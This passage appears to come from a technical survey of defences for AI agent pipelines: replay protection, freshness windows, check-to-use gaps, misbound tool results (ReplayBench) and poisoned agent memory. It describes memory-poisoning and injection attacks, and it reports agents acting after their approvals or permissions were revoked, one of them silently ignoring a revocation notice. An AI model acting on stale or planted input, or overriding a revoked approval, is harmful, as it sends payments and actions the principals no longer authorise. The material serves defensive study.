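Servers that accept the same messages need a shared record of the messages they have received, or an attacker can send a copy to a server that has not seen the original. Neuman requires this of Kerberos services that share an identity and have no other protection against replay.

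*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) tested repeats by submitting 452 authorisation tokens a second time, immediately after their first use. The program rejected all of them, which confirms that the lookup works within a single running process. The test did not cover a restart or a second session, where a missing or separate store would matter.

### Sequence numbers and hash chains

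A gateway can number the steps of a session and accept only the next one, instead of remembering many nonces. *Protecting Context and Prompts* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) does this in its "authenticated context". Context here means the application's record of a session, including conversation history and intermediate results, not just the text a model receives at one step. Each record belongs to one user or agent and has a sequence number that starts at zero.

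When the payments agent calls a tool, its program signs the request together with the current number, say 41. An enforcement point in front of the tool compares this number with the one in the record and rejects the request unless they match. After the call, the program raises the number in the record to 42, so the enforcement point will reject a copy of the old request. The check needs only one stored number per session. But if the agent prepares two calls at once, both may carry 41, and the second will fail unless the program signs it again with 42.

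A sequence number must also be tied to its session. Every session starts at zero, so Monday's request number 5 could pass the check if replayed on Tuesday when the new session reaches 5. Rajagopalan and Rao include the session's identifier in the signature and also check the timestamp.

To detect changes to the record, the program computes a new value after every step:

H(n+1) = SHA256( H(n) ‖ signature of the request ‖ result )

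SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any text into a short value, and in practice nobody can find a different text with the same value. In a hash chain, each value is computed from the current result and the previous value, so changing an old result changes every later value. If somebody inserts a line that gives a user administrator rights, the recomputed chain will not match the stored one.

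A hash chain can show that a record is unaltered, but not that it is current. If an attacker restores Monday's complete record, including its sequence number and final hash, the record will still be internally consistent. To detect this, the operator has to keep the latest sequence number and hash somewhere the attacker cannot overwrite. The chain also doesn't detect false information that arrives through a permitted tool call, such as an invoice with a false account number.

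Rajagopalan and Rao claim more about replay than their evidence supports. They give four theorems about permissions, such as that a later instruction cannot gain rights its parent lacked. One of their tables cites the third theorem as the guarantee against replay, but that theorem only limits how many times one instruction can give rise to another. Their pseudocode for the enforcement point checks the signature and the permissions, but not the sequence number that the text describes. They report 100% detection with no false positives across six kinds of attack, including replay, but leave the full evaluation details to appendices. The sequence check is sound in principle, but the theorems do not prove that it works, and the published results are too brief to show how thoroughly Rajagopalan and Rao tested it.

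### A freshness check next to a cryptographic proof

Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández are more cautious about what they have shown. In their design, an agent proves to a gateway that a request satisfies a policy without revealing the private information behind it, such as the agent's secret key or its access level. This is a zero-knowledge proof. The gateway accepts a request only if the proof is valid and the following condition holds:

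Fresh(n, t, N) = 1 if n ∉ N and t_min ≤ t ≤ t_max, and 0 otherwise

The limits t_min and t_max are the ends of the permitted time window. The proof covers n and t, so an attacker cannot replace them without invalidating it. But the proof itself cannot show whether the gateway has seen n before, because that depends on a store that changes with every request. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández sketch the following limit on an attacker's chance of a successful replay:

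chance of replay ≤ chance of breaking the proof system + chance that the gateway fails

With good cryptography, the first term is negligible. The second term depends on ordinary software keeping its store intact and its clock correct. The paper calls the argument informal and leaves full proofs for future work.

In one prototype, the gateway checks nonces and times, and the proof covers the agent's identity and a fixed plan of action. Producing a proof took an average of 352 milliseconds and checking it took 309, including the time to start a new process for each run. The prototype does not yet tie the proof to the circumstances in which the agent acts, or show that the agent then carries out the plan the gateway approved.

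A signature is probably enough for the wholesaler. The gateway belongs to the same company as the manager and is allowed to see the whole approval, so a proof that hides the details would add little. The freshness check would be the same with either one.

### Choosing the length of the window

A window of 30 or 300 seconds suits a request sent from one program to another, but it is too short when a manager approves an invoice at 17:55 for a payment run at 9:00 the next morning. When setting the window for approvals and stored information, the operator has to consider how quickly the facts behind them change.

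Suppose the relevant state changes at an average rate r, and changes occur independently of each other. In a very short time dt, the probability of no change is 1 − r·dt. Over a longer time a, these probabilities multiply to exp(−ra). The chance that an input of age a is out of date is therefore

P(out of date) = 1 − exp(−ra)

| Age of the input | One change an hour | One change a day | One change a year |
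|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 8.0% | 0.35% | 0.001% |
| 60 minutes | 63% | 4.1% | 0.011% |
| 1 day | Nearly 100% | 63% | 0.27% |
| 30 days | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 7.9% |

These figures are for an input at the end of its window. If ages are spread evenly over a 60-minute window and the state changes once a day, the average risk is about 2.1%. The operator can also calculate the window from a tolerable risk p, using W = −ln(1 − p) / r. With one change a day and a tolerable risk of 1%, the window is about 14 minutes.

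The result depends heavily on r, which the operator should take from its own records. A daily average can mislead if all changes occur during an eight-hour working day. One change a day is then one every eight working hours, and a 60-minute window allows up to an 11.8% chance during those hours that an approval is out of date. The formula also does not describe an attacker who can choose the moment. Someone who knows that the manager has just withdrawn an approval can use a copy immediately, when the chance that it is out of date is already 100%. W still limits how long that copy remains useful.

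A shorter window means more fetching. Suppose the program keeps a copy of a spending limit and fetches it again whenever the copy is older than W. Let c be the cost of a fetch, q the number of uses per hour, and h the average loss when the program uses an outdated limit. If there are many uses in each window and changes are rare, the hourly cost is roughly

cost(W) = c/W + q·h·r·W/2

The first term is the cost of fetching. The second is the expected loss from outdated copies, whose average age is W/2. The sum is lowest at

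W = √( 2c / (q·h·r) )

Suppose a fetch costs 1 cent, the program uses the limit 60 times an hour, and the limit changes once a day. If using an outdated limit causes an average loss of 2 cents, the best window is about 38 minutes. If the loss is 2 euros, the best window is just under four minutes. At 200 euros it is 23 seconds, which is shorter than the average gap between uses, so the program might as well fetch the limit every time. The wholesaler should likewise look up a supplier's bank details before each large payment, since the lookup costs very little compared with 4,800 euros sent to the wrong account.

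Asking a person again takes much more time and effort than a database lookup. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that repeated requests for approval tire people and encourage them to grant broad permissions that the system saves. A window that is too short can therefore lead people to grant approvals that are far too broad. The paper also explains that an expiry time is only a partial answer, because an approval may still be within its window after the task has finished, or run out halfway through a task that is still legitimate. It recommends recording other limits, such as how many times the agent may use the approval, and cancelling the approval when certain events occur. For the wholesaler, an approval could end after one payment, after three working days or when the supplier's bank account changes, whichever comes first.

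### Approvals whose lifetime depends on the situation

A fixed window treats every approval alike, even though some are much closer to becoming wrong than others. *Approved Too Late* (Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik, 2026) studies this problem in systems that adjust themselves, such as a sensor network that changes its radio settings. A controller proposes an action and an LLM approves or rejects it, but the system keeps changing while the LLM decides. If the LLM takes two seconds and the controller works in quarter-second steps, the approval arrives eight steps late.

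Shraga and colleagues recorded the state at every step in five simulators. They used a fixed rule to judge whether each proposed action was acceptable when it was checked and again some steps later. In DeltaIoT, which simulates a sensor network, an action was acceptable if packet loss, the share of messages that went missing, was at most 10%. After eight steps, the verdict had changed in 48.4% of cases in DeltaIoT and in 5.3% in Simdex, which simulates assigning jobs to computers. The other three simulators fell in between. These figures also include actions that were unacceptable at first and became acceptable later.

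In DeltaIoT and one other simulator, the rate was already close to 48% after a single step and hardly rose afterwards. This does not fit the exponential formula, under which a very recent verdict should nearly always be right. One would expect a rate near 50% if the state crossed the limit so often that the old verdict was almost useless for predicting the new one, though Shraga and colleagues note that the curves alone cannot establish the cause. Shortening the window from eight steps to one would help little in such a system. In mRUBiS, a simulated online marketplace that repairs its own faults, the rate rose from 16.5% after one step to 32.7% after eight, so a shorter window would help there.

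To set a separate lifetime for each approval, Shraga and colleagues divide its safety margin by the recent speed of change:

lifetime = min( maximum, margin / volatility )

The margin is the distance between the current measurement and the limit, or zero if the measurement is on the wrong side of the limit. The volatility is a running average of how much the measurement changes from one step to the next, in which the newest change has a weight of 10%. A small minimum for the volatility prevents a momentarily steady measurement from producing a very long lifetime. If packet loss is 6% and the limit is 10%, the margin is 4 percentage points. With an average change of 0.4 points a step, the approval lasts ten steps, unless the maximum lifetime is shorter, and is still usable after eight. With an average change of 0.8 points, it lasts only five, so after eight steps the system rejects it and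 carries out a fallback action.

A sudden jump in the measurement can still make an approval invalid before it expires, because the volatility is an average rate of change.

The next table gives the share of approvals that were correct when given but wrong eight steps later. The approvals in this test came from the fixed rule, so that an LLM's mistakes could not affect the comparison.

| Simulator | No freshness check | Margin and volatility | Margin only | Volatility only |
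|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaIoT | 24.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 23.9% |
| SimTune | 24.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 24.0% |
| mRUBiS | 13.8% | 1.8% | 0.0% | 8.9% |
| Switch | 6.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.7% |
| Simdex | 3.4% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.6% |

The version that used only the margin had the lowest rates, but a method can also reach zero by rejecting almost everything. Shraga and colleagues therefore compared the simulated system's performance in DeltaIoT, where a higher reward is better. The average reward was −960 both without a freshness check and with the combined method. It fell to −1,050 with the margin-only version and to −1,200 with a fixed deadline, which rejected every approval beyond a certain age. This suggests that a fixed window can reduce performance unnecessarily, but the result comes from one simulator with one deadline, and another deadline might have done better.

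Shraga and colleagues separately examined approvals from four language models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku. In DeltaIoT, 11.5% to 36.8% of approved actions, depending on the model, were unacceptable eight steps later. Some of these approvals may have been wrong from the start, so the figures do not measure staleness alone. They have not yet tested the combined method on language-model approvals, and their experiments include no attacker. An attacker who could make a measurement look steady would lengthen the lifetime.

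The method also needs a quantity that approaches a limit gradually, such as the wholesaler's purchasing budget. If 2,000 euros would remain after a payment and the balance normally changes by 250 euros an hour, the approval could last up to eight hours. The method doesn't work for a bank account number, which becomes wrong as soon as the supplier closes the account.

### The gap between the check and the payment

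An approval that passes every check can still become invalid before the agent acts on it. Suppose the gateway accepts the approval at 14:01:29, the manager withdraws it one second later, and the payment goes out at 14:01:31. This is called a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. A shorter window makes it less likely but cannot eliminate it while the check and the payment are separate operations.

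*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories for three agent products whose developers had since fixed the problems. In five, an approval remained usable after the facts behind it had changed, for example because somebody had rewritten the approved script. In the other 12, those facts hadn't changed, but the agent's action went beyond what the approval covered. A freshness window could have helped only with the first five, because the other 12 needed a closer match between the approval and the action.

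He proposes that the component that makes the change permanent should do the final check as part of the same operation. For the wholesaler, this would be the database that records a payment order. It would have to confirm that the approval is still in force and covers this exact payment, and that the bank details are the version the manager saw. It would also check that any earlier steps are complete and that nobody has cancelled the task.

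These facts must belong to the same approval. In Santos-Grueiro's example, approval 3 refers to version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket changes to version 8, and somebody gives and then withdraws approval 4 for the new version. Approval 3 is still in force, and version 8 is current. A program that checks these two facts separately could therefore accept a change to version 8 that nobody currently approves. His method prevents this by requiring every piece of evidence to identify the approval it belongs to.

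He verified this property in a model of the system using Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The proof assumes that the services supplying the evidence are honest and never reuse an approval's identifier, and that every protected action passes through the final check. It cannot cover facts that the operator's policy leaves out.

Santos-Grueiro's tests show why the agent should not be responsible for noticing that an approval has changed. Five models received tasks and the rule for when they were authorised to act. When an approval changed without notice, all five usually completed the task anyway, even with a tool that would have revealed the change. A timely notice prevented nearly all unauthorised actions by the GPT, Fable and Sonnet models, but fewer by Qwen and Gemma.

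In another test, coding agents used OpenHands, a framework for such agents, to fix a bug and tried to publish the result to the live system after their permission to do so was withdrawn. All 12 unauthorised changes went through when the publishing service checked only whether the code was the expected version, but none did with the final check in place. In 11 of 12 cases without a notice, the agents instead published to a test system for which they had separate permission. The instructions had named this alternative, so an agent without an alternative might have stopped.

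The extra check added less than a millisecond on average to a process that took 47 to 57 milliseconds. Fetching the current approval from another service would usually take longer than the check.

If the wholesaler uses one service to manage approvals and another to record payments, the two may not be able to check the approval and record the payment in a single operation. Santos-Grueiro solves this by having the approval service issue a short-lived, single-use reservation for one exact payment. The payment service uses up the reservation in the same operation that records the payment. Withdrawing the approval after the reservation is issued may not stop the payment, so the reservation should last only as long as the payment service normally needs.

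## Genuine tool results replayed into the wrong task

An agent relies on tool results as much as on approvals, and a result can also end up in the wrong task. *TRAP* (Zhi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two orders. One task checks the status of order 1837, and a separate task has to cancel order 2941. The program that runs the agents delivers the status of order 1837 to the cancellation task. The agent takes it as the answer to its own enquiry and cancels order 1837.

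Zhi and colleagues call this tool-result misbinding: an agent uses a genuine, unaltered result in a situation for which it is not valid. A situation C is the task, the state of the outside world and the point the work has reached. B(r, C) is 1 if the result r belongs to situation C and 0 if it does not. For the status of order 1837, B is 1 in the task that requested it and 0 in the cancellation task. The result's content is the same in both tasks, so checking that it is true and unaltered gives the same outcome in both.

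Zhi and colleagues assume that an attacker or a faulty component can deliver an old result to the wrong place. Neither can alter the result, bypass the checks on the agent's actions or change the order database directly, so any wrong action must be the agent's own choice. Because the result contains no injected instruction, the known-answer check described earlier has nothing to detect.

### Faults that misdirect results without an attacker

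The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to tools. GitHub's *GHSA-345P-7CG4-V4C7* (2026) describes a fault in MCP's official TypeScript library. Each client numbers its requests from 0. If a server handles several clients through one shared transport (the object that manages their connections), a single table records which connection is waiting for which request number.

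Suppose the payments agent sends request 0 to look up supplier 117's bank details. A moment later, a second agent sends its own request 0 about supplier 305. The second request overwrites the first one's entry in the table, so the answer about supplier 117 goes to the agent that asked about supplier 305. A server that creates a new transport and server object for every request avoids the problem.

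OSV's *CVE-2026-25536* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, lists versions 1.10.0 to 1.25.3 as affected and rates the severity as high (7.1). From version 1.26.0, the library stops with an error when a server reuses these objects incorrectly. The fault also affected software built on the library. GitLab's *GHSA-w2fm-25vw-vh7f* (2026) warns that servers using older versions of the package mcp-handler could share tool results and login information between clients. These advisories show that tool results can reach the wrong client, but they do not describe an agent acting on one.

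Users of other agent frameworks have reported similar mix-ups. Zhi and colleagues cite a LangGraph.js report in which data from one conversation thread contaminated another and affected its later tool calls. *Parallel astream() on the same compiled graph leaks messages between streams*, a post on LangChain's forum, traces a leak between simultaneous runs to a list that both modify. In *Session state contamination happening in concurrent agno agent instants*, arun477 found that Agno agents with different session identifiers had the same session state, although their message histories remained separate. The problem did not occur when the agents ran in separate processes.

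Agno's *Per-request isolation delivers safer concurrency and simpler multi-tenant operations* (2026) announced that every request now runs on a fresh copy of the agent to stop state from leaking between requests. Such a leak may or may not have caused arun477's problem.

### How ReplayBench constructs a case

Zhi and colleagues built a benchmark called ReplayBench to measure how agents respond to misdirected results. Its 19 scenarios include email, payments, prescriptions, software releases and smart-home control. Each case has a source run and a target run. In the source run, the agent calls a tool in a sandbox (a closed test environment) and receives a genuine result. The benchmark stores that result and delivers it unchanged when the target run is waiting for a tool result.

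The cases cover four types of failure:

| Failure | What is wrong with the result | Equivalent in the purchasing pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-task | It belongs to another task and object | Supplier 117's bank details reach the task for supplier 305 |
| Stale context | The facts behind it have changed | The manager has withdrawn the approval |
| Duplicate effect | The agent has already acted on it | The approval returns after the payment has gone out |
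| Out of order | It arrives at the wrong point in the work | An approval arrives after somebody has cancelled the order |

A recovery program can read the old result from a database, a message queue can deliver it again, or the program can restore it as part of a saved session. Zhi and colleagues built simple versions of these three delivery routes and do not claim that any particular product has a flaw in them.

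ReplayBench records whether the result reached the agent, whether the agent chose a wrong action and whether the gateway accepted that action. After the run, an independent checker examines the stored data in the sandbox. The main measure is the final-state error rate:

final-state error rate = valid runs that leave a wrong state / all valid runs

Runs that the model provider blocked, or that returned an empty response, do not count as valid.

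### Cross-task errors in eight models

The main test used cross-task replay in seven scenarios, with eight models and three agent frameworks. Each of the 168 combinations normally had ten trials. The mean final-state error rate was 0.649, and in 64 combinations every valid run ended in a wrong state.

| Model | Mean final-state error rate | Combinations in which every valid run failed | 95% confidence interval for the mean |
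|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.967 | 17 of 21 | 0.933 to 0.995 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.943 | 19 of 21 | 0.838 to 1.000 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.876 | 12 of 21 | 0.790 to 0.948 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.843 | 9 of 21 | 0.738 to 0.924 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.719 | 2 of 21 | 0.643 to 0.786 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.610 | 5 of 21 | 0.486 to 0.733 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.219 | 0 of 21 | 0.124 to 0.324 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.019 | 0 of 21 | 0.000 to 0.048 |

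The framework made little difference on average, with mean rates of 0.607 for LlamaIndex, 0.655 for the OpenAI Agents SDK and 0.686 for LangGraph. The model accounted for about 74% of the variation between combinations, the scenario for 6% and the framework for less than 1%. But the framework could matter a great deal in a particular case. In the email scenario, Gemini 3.8 Flash made no errors with LlamaIndex but made one every time with the OpenAI Agents SDK.

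The misdirected result nearly always reached the agent, and the gateway accepted almost every wrong action because it did not check which task a result belonged to, so the outcome depended mainly on what the model did with the result.

Ten trials give only a rough estimate of the error rate for any one combination. Even with no errors, the true rate could be as high as 28%. When Zhi and colleagues extended four combinations to 30 trials, GPT-5.5's error rate in the file-sharing scenario rose from 0.70 to 0.87, and Qwen's rose from zero to 0.07.

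They also varied how similar the two tasks were, using GPT-5.5 with LlamaIndex. In the email scenario, the agent always rejected a result from a calendar check, a very different kind of task. In the file-sharing scenario, it shared the wrong report in at least 80% of trials in every setting, and in every trial when the result came from a payee check. The similarity of the two objects' names had no clear effect in either scenario, so giving suppliers more distinctive names may not help much.

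### An instruction that made the error easier

An important caveat to these rates is that, in one email case, the user's instruction makes the mistake much easier. Zhi and colleagues print the full instruction, which tells the agent to verify attachment B but adds that, if the check is still in progress, the agent may act on an approved object already visible in the session. The agent uses this permission when it receives the approval for attachment A and sends A, although A is still the wrong attachment for the task.

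The case comes from a comparison that reused matching runs from the main test, so the same permission probably applied to at least the email runs there. The mean of 0.649 may therefore reflect both confusion between tasks and willingness to take a shortcut the user allowed. The error rate could be much lower if an operator's instructions name one order and offer no alternative.

The same comparison tested whether models that resist prompt injection also resist replay. In the injection runs, Zhi and colleagues added an instruction to the replayed result telling the agent to act on the wrong object. DeepSeek made no errors under injection in either scenario but made an error in every replay run. GLM-5.3 also made no errors under injection, but its replay error rates were 0.60 and 0.80. Qwen showed the opposite pattern in the file-sharing scenario, with no replay errors but an error rate of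 0.20 under injection. A good score on one test therefore cannot substitute for running the other.

### The right object at the wrong time

Zhi and colleagues tested the three remaining failure types (stale context, duplicate results and out-of-order results) on all eight models and three frameworks in the file-sharing scenario. In these tests, a result could concern the right file and still be unusable, for example because somebody had revoked the approval. The error rate was 1.0 in 22 of the 24 model-framework combinations for stale context, 21 for duplicates and 21 for out-of-order results.

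Qwen made no cross-task errors in this scenario but failed every time on the other three types. It could apparently detect a mismatched file name but not a lapsed approval. Claude Opus 5 accounted for several of the eight combinations with a failure rate below 1.0. At least one of the eight involved GPT-5.6 Sol, so Claude accounted for at most seven and failed every time in at least two of its nine combinations.

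Only GPT-5.5 with LlamaIndex was tested on all 228 combinations of 19 scenarios, four failure types and three delivery routes. Its mean error rate was 0.989. The mean for cross-task replay was 0.954, and every combination involving the other three types had a rate of 1.0. These figures are not comparable with the 0.649, because they come from one model that also did badly in the main test. The uniform failures are also weak evidence about a model's judgement if nothing in its context showed that the approval was no longer valid.

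State can also become outdated when a program stops and later continues. In *A checkpointer that accepts two concurrent writers still scores conformance_level = FULL*, a LangChain forum user describes a test with two processes that write to the same saved conversation. The user paused one process, and the history split into two branches. The storage component still received full marks in the framework's conformance tests. The demonstration ran on one machine, without a real network failure.

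### Age labels and notices of revocation

If models accept old results because they cannot see how old the results are, adding a date might solve the problem. Zhi and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.5 and LlamaIndex in the file-sharing scenario. They delivered an approval for one report to a task about another. In some runs the agent could see three added fields, which described the result's age, its epoch and the version of the underlying state. In the others, the program removed these fields before the agent read the result. There were ten trials per setting, and the final-state error rates were as follows:

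| Age of the result | Labels hidden | Labels visible |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Intermediate | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Highly stale | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The result in the first row is expected, because an accurate age label gives the agent no reason to reject a fresh approval, even one for the wrong report.

In the highly stale runs, the agent acted on the result in six of ten trials even though the label described it in words as highly stale. An ordinary timestamp would probably be less effective, because the model would need the current time and its own cutoff for staleness. The improvement is also uncertain with so few trials. If the labels had no effect, a difference at least as large as ten errors against six would still occur by chance about 9% of the time.

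A separate experiment compared three conditions. In the unchanged condition, the old authorisation was still in force. In the implicit condition, the state of the resource had changed, and in the explicit condition, the agent learned that the authorisation had been revoked. The error rate was 1.0 in the first two conditions and 0.2 in the third. This drop from ten errors to two is very unlikely to be due to chance.

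The two remaining errors show why a notice is not a reliable safeguard. In one run that Zhi and colleagues describe, the agent received the revocation notice, did not mention it and shared the file. In another, the agent recognised the revocation and took no action.

The implicit condition is harder to interpret because its descriptions conflict. In the main description, the state changes without any explicit notice to the model, but in the account of a sample run, the model sees that the state has changed. If the second description is right, the agent ignored a general notice of change and responded only to one about its authorisation. Both experiments used a single scenario, model and framework, and GPT-5.5 is one of the more vulnerable models, so a label or notice could affect other models quite differently.

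### Three checks at the gateway

Zhi and colleagues also tested three checks that run in ordinary code and leave the model's prompt unchanged.

**Call-ID binding** gives every tool call an identifier. The gateway withholds any result whose identifier doesn't match that of the call the task is waiting for. The payments agent that looked up supplier 305 would never see the result of another agent's lookup of supplier 117.

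With **one-shot tickets**, the agent can see the result, but every action that changes something requires an unused ticket from the current session. If an old approval reappears after the payment, the gateway refuses a second payment because the approval's ticket has already been used.

**World-state epochs** work like the supplier counter in the previous section. Each revocation, completed action or cancellation raises the object's counter, and the gateway refuses any action based on a result with an outdated counter value.

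The test used GPT-5.5 with LlamaIndex, covering cross-task replay in the email scenario and all four failure types in the file-sharing scenario. Without a check, the final-state error rates ranged from 0.70 to 1.00. All three checks reduced them to zero, but at different points:

| Check | Replayed result reached the agent | Agent chose a wrong action | Gateway accepted it | Final-state error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
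| Call-ID binding | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One-shot ticket | 100% | 90–100% | 0% | 0% |
| World-state epoch | 100% | 80–100% | 0% | 0% |

With tickets and epochs, the agent was still nearly always misled, but errors fell to zero because the gateway refused the action. This protection works only for actions that pass through the gateway. If the payments agent can email supplier 117's bank details to supplier 305 through a tool that needs no ticket, the ticket check will not stop it.

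Why the epoch check worked against cross-task replay is unclear. If the approval for the first report is still current, its epoch should match that report's counter, and the gateway should let the agent share it. In the sample result for the email scenario, the epoch value seems to identify the case and object, so the gateway may have compared it with the value for the target task. An operator who uses a plain counter for each supplier should not expect it to catch a current result from the wrong task.

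Call-ID binding depends on unique identifiers. In the MCP fault, both clients were waiting for an answer to request 0, so a check of the number alone would have accepted the wrong answer. The gateway must either use identifiers that cannot repeat across clients, such as long random strings, or also check the client and session.

### Why matching the object is not enough

A simpler check compares only the object, for example by refusing a result about supplier 117 in a task about supplier 305. Zhi and colleagues tested this in the file-sharing scenario, when the result arrived and again when the agent tried to act. The check stopped all cross-task errors.

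The name check caught no duplicates. In every trial, the agent had already shared a report when the old approval for that report was replayed. The names matched, so the gateway accepted the action again. Comparing names cannot show whether the agent has already carried out the action.

The object check also let through every wrong action in the stale and out-of-order cases, but the recorded final-state error rate for these cases was zero because the test reset the sandbox before the checker ran. Zhi and colleagues point this out and warn against reading the zeros as successful protection.

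### Legitimate work under the checks

A gateway could prevent every error by refusing every action, so each defence trial had a second phase. In this phase, the test switched off the replay, restored a state in which a legitimate action was possible, and let the agent request a new result and finish its task. With all three checks on, the gateway refused none of these legitimate actions, and the agent completed the task every time.

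This evidence is weaker than it appears because Zhi and colleagues excluded trials in which the recovery phase did not complete. If a check caused some of those failures, the published rates would not reflect that. The test also covered only five combinations of scenario and failure type, with one model and one framework, and included no attacker who tried to defeat the checks.

The legitimate action always used a new result, so the test did not cover old results that the task still needs. Suppose the payments agent's program crashes during a bank-details lookup, and the result arrives after the program restarts. The result is genuine and belongs to the right task, but call-ID binding will reject it unless the program saved its list of pending calls. The agent can easily repeat a lookup, but repeating a payment request is safe only with the duplicate handling described in the previous section.

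AWS guidance recommends setting an expiry time on an agent's saved state and making the agent's steps idempotent, so that repeating a step with the same input gives the same result. Expiry limits how long a saved session can be resumed, and idempotent steps prevent duplicate effects when a session is resumed before it expires.

### What an age limit lets through

If the gateway enforces an age limit by refusing every approval older than an hour, a model cannot bypass the limit by ignoring the date, as it could with the labels in the experiment. Zhi and colleagues did not test such a limit, but one that covered the highly stale results would have stopped them in all ten trials instead of four. It would also have let every fresh result through, and those led to an error every time.

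The MCP fault misdirects results when two clients send requests at the same time, so a misdirected answer may be less than a second old. Any freshness window long enough for normal work would accept it. The answer could also pass the other two conditions of the acceptance rule from the previous section. Its signature would be valid because nobody has altered the answer, and its nonce would be new because the task that requested it never received it.

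The gateway therefore has to compare the result with the task as well. For a result r, the combined rule could be:

accept r if age(r) ≤ W, call(r) = the pending call, and epoch(r) = the object's current epoch

Here W is the freshness window. The age condition is useful alongside the other two because an epoch rises only when somebody records a change. If supplier 117 closes its bank account without telling the wholesaler, the epoch stays the same, and only the age condition will eventually force a new lookup.

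Even this rule applies only when a result arrives or an agent acts. The LangChain forum post *Agent with Checkpointer Reusing Tool Results in Continuing Conversations*, by the user juancarlos_la, describes an agent that correctly answered a question about one company. When asked about a second company in the same conversation, the agent gave information about the first or found nothing, and cited the first company's documents. The cause is unconfirmed. The tool may have returned old results, or the agent may not have called it. If the agent didn't call the tool, the gateway would have had no new result to check, and the old documents had been right for the first question when they arrived.

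## Expiry dates for agent memory and retrieved documents

An agent may save a tool result to persistent memory, which is text it stores in one session and reads back in a later one, so checking the result only on arrival is not enough. An expiry date applies a freshness window to the stored copy, and the program stops giving that copy to the model once it is older than the window. Operators can also set expiry dates for documents in a retrieval collection.

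### How planted text waits

Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) describes a hypothetical attack based on cases that security researchers reported to the company. A user opens a shared document with instructions hidden in its formatting, and the assistant processes it without doing anything unusual. Days later, a message in another conversation triggers the instructions. The assistant writes the attacker's text to its memory, and the attacker then receives every update to the user's schedule. The delay makes the attack harder to investigate because the harm occurs in a conversation unrelated to the document.

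The trigger can be common. *Memory poisoning in AI agents* (Schneider, 2026) describes an attack on the memory of Google's Gemini that activated only when users typed ordinary words of agreement, as they do in nearly every conversation.

Planted text can also spread beyond the memory store. *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, from the software security foundation OWASP, describes MemoryTrap, a flaw Cisco found in the coding agent Claude Code. A developer copied a software project, the agent suggested installing the missing packages, and the developer agreed. The malicious content then reached the agent's persistent memory, its system prompt and its global hooks (scripts that run automatically). It continued to influence the agent in other projects and after a reboot. In response, Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt. An expiry date on memory entries alone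 would have left the altered hooks in place.

### Companies that want assistants to remember them

Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) shows that ordinary businesses now attempt memory poisoning, which the expert quoted by IT Pro earlier considered mainly something that researchers demonstrate. Over 60 days, Microsoft examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts attempting this, from 31 companies in fields including health, finance and legal services. The links typically sat behind a "Summarize with AI" button on a website. Clicking the button opened the user's assistant with a prefilled prompt that asked for a summary and also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft traced the practice to freely available tools that add such buttons to websites.

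The 50 prompts are attempts, and Microsoft does not report how many assistants stored the text. It reports that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some earlier cases in its own Copilot. Its search also covered only links in email.

Microsoft advises users to review their assistant's stored memories, delete suspicious ones and consider a full reset after clicking a questionable link. It also gives security teams sample searches that can find such links in the past 30 days of records. If an assistant keeps memories for longer than that, the team may find a suspicious entry but not the click that produced it, so the entry would need to include a record of its source.

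### How often agents act on stored text

Success rates for memory poisoning can refer to different steps of the attack. Schneider cites a rate of over 95% for MINJA, a method that plants entries through ordinary queries, but this rate covers only the injection. For the attack to succeed, the agent must also act on the entry later.

*Proof-of-Execution Memory* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) measured this second step, assuming that the attacker could already write to memory, for example through a compromised plugin. The planted entries were false records that the agent had already completed a safety step, such as validating a source, so that it would skip that step. They contained no instructions. When Rahman and Kim worded the entries to avoid known warning signs, the attack succeeded in 295 of 300 runs with GPT-4o, 294 with GPT-4o-mini and 133 with the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. A filter for suspicious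 wording did not reduce these numbers.

Rahman and Kim conclude that the threat grows as models become more capable, but their evidence is weak. They tested three older models, two of them from the same family, and all three failed every time when the entries were worded more openly. Louck (2026) tested eight models in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, and the results do not show a simple trend either. Without a defence, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out at most 10% of the attacks in any of three styles, while Gemini 2.5 Flash carried out up to 68%.

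Louck also tested whether planted entries lose their effect over time. With zero to eight unrelated sessions between the planting and the trigger, the attack's success rate against undefended agents stayed between 51% and 61%. An entry that nobody removes apparently remains just as dangerous, though Louck measured the delay in sessions, not days.

Rahman and Kim's own defence is a log of the safety steps the agent carried out. Only trusted code can write to the log, and the agent may skip a step only if the log contains a matching event. This stopped every forged entry in their tests. In its basic form, the rule compares the step and the subject but not the date, so a supplier check from January would still justify skipping one in June. An operator could add a time to each event and apply a freshness window. The attacker could not change that time by editing the agent's memory.

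### A 30-day limit and an entry that acts on day 10

Suppose an attacker takes over supplier 117's portal account and uploads an invoice with a false account number on 1 June. The reader agent stores the number the same day. The wholesaler's program refuses any memory entry older than 30 days.

On 11 June, the payments agent has to pay supplier 117. The entry is ten days old, so the program supplies it, and 4,800 euros go to the attacker. The entry remains usable through 1 July. If the wholesaler pays this supplier every ten days and nobody notices the missing money, the attacker receives the payments on days 10, 20 and 30, or 14,400 euros in total. Without an expiry date, the attacker would receive 36 such payments in a year, so the limit prevents 33 of them but not the first three.

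A limit of nine days would have stopped the payment on day 10 but not one on day 2. How much an expiry date helps therefore depends on how soon the trigger is likely to occur. If triggers occur at random with an average rate of λ per day, the earlier formula for outdated inputs also gives the chance that at least one occurs within a window of W days:

P(entry acts before it expires) = 1 − exp(−λW)

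This assumes that the agent always obeys the entry when the trigger occurs.

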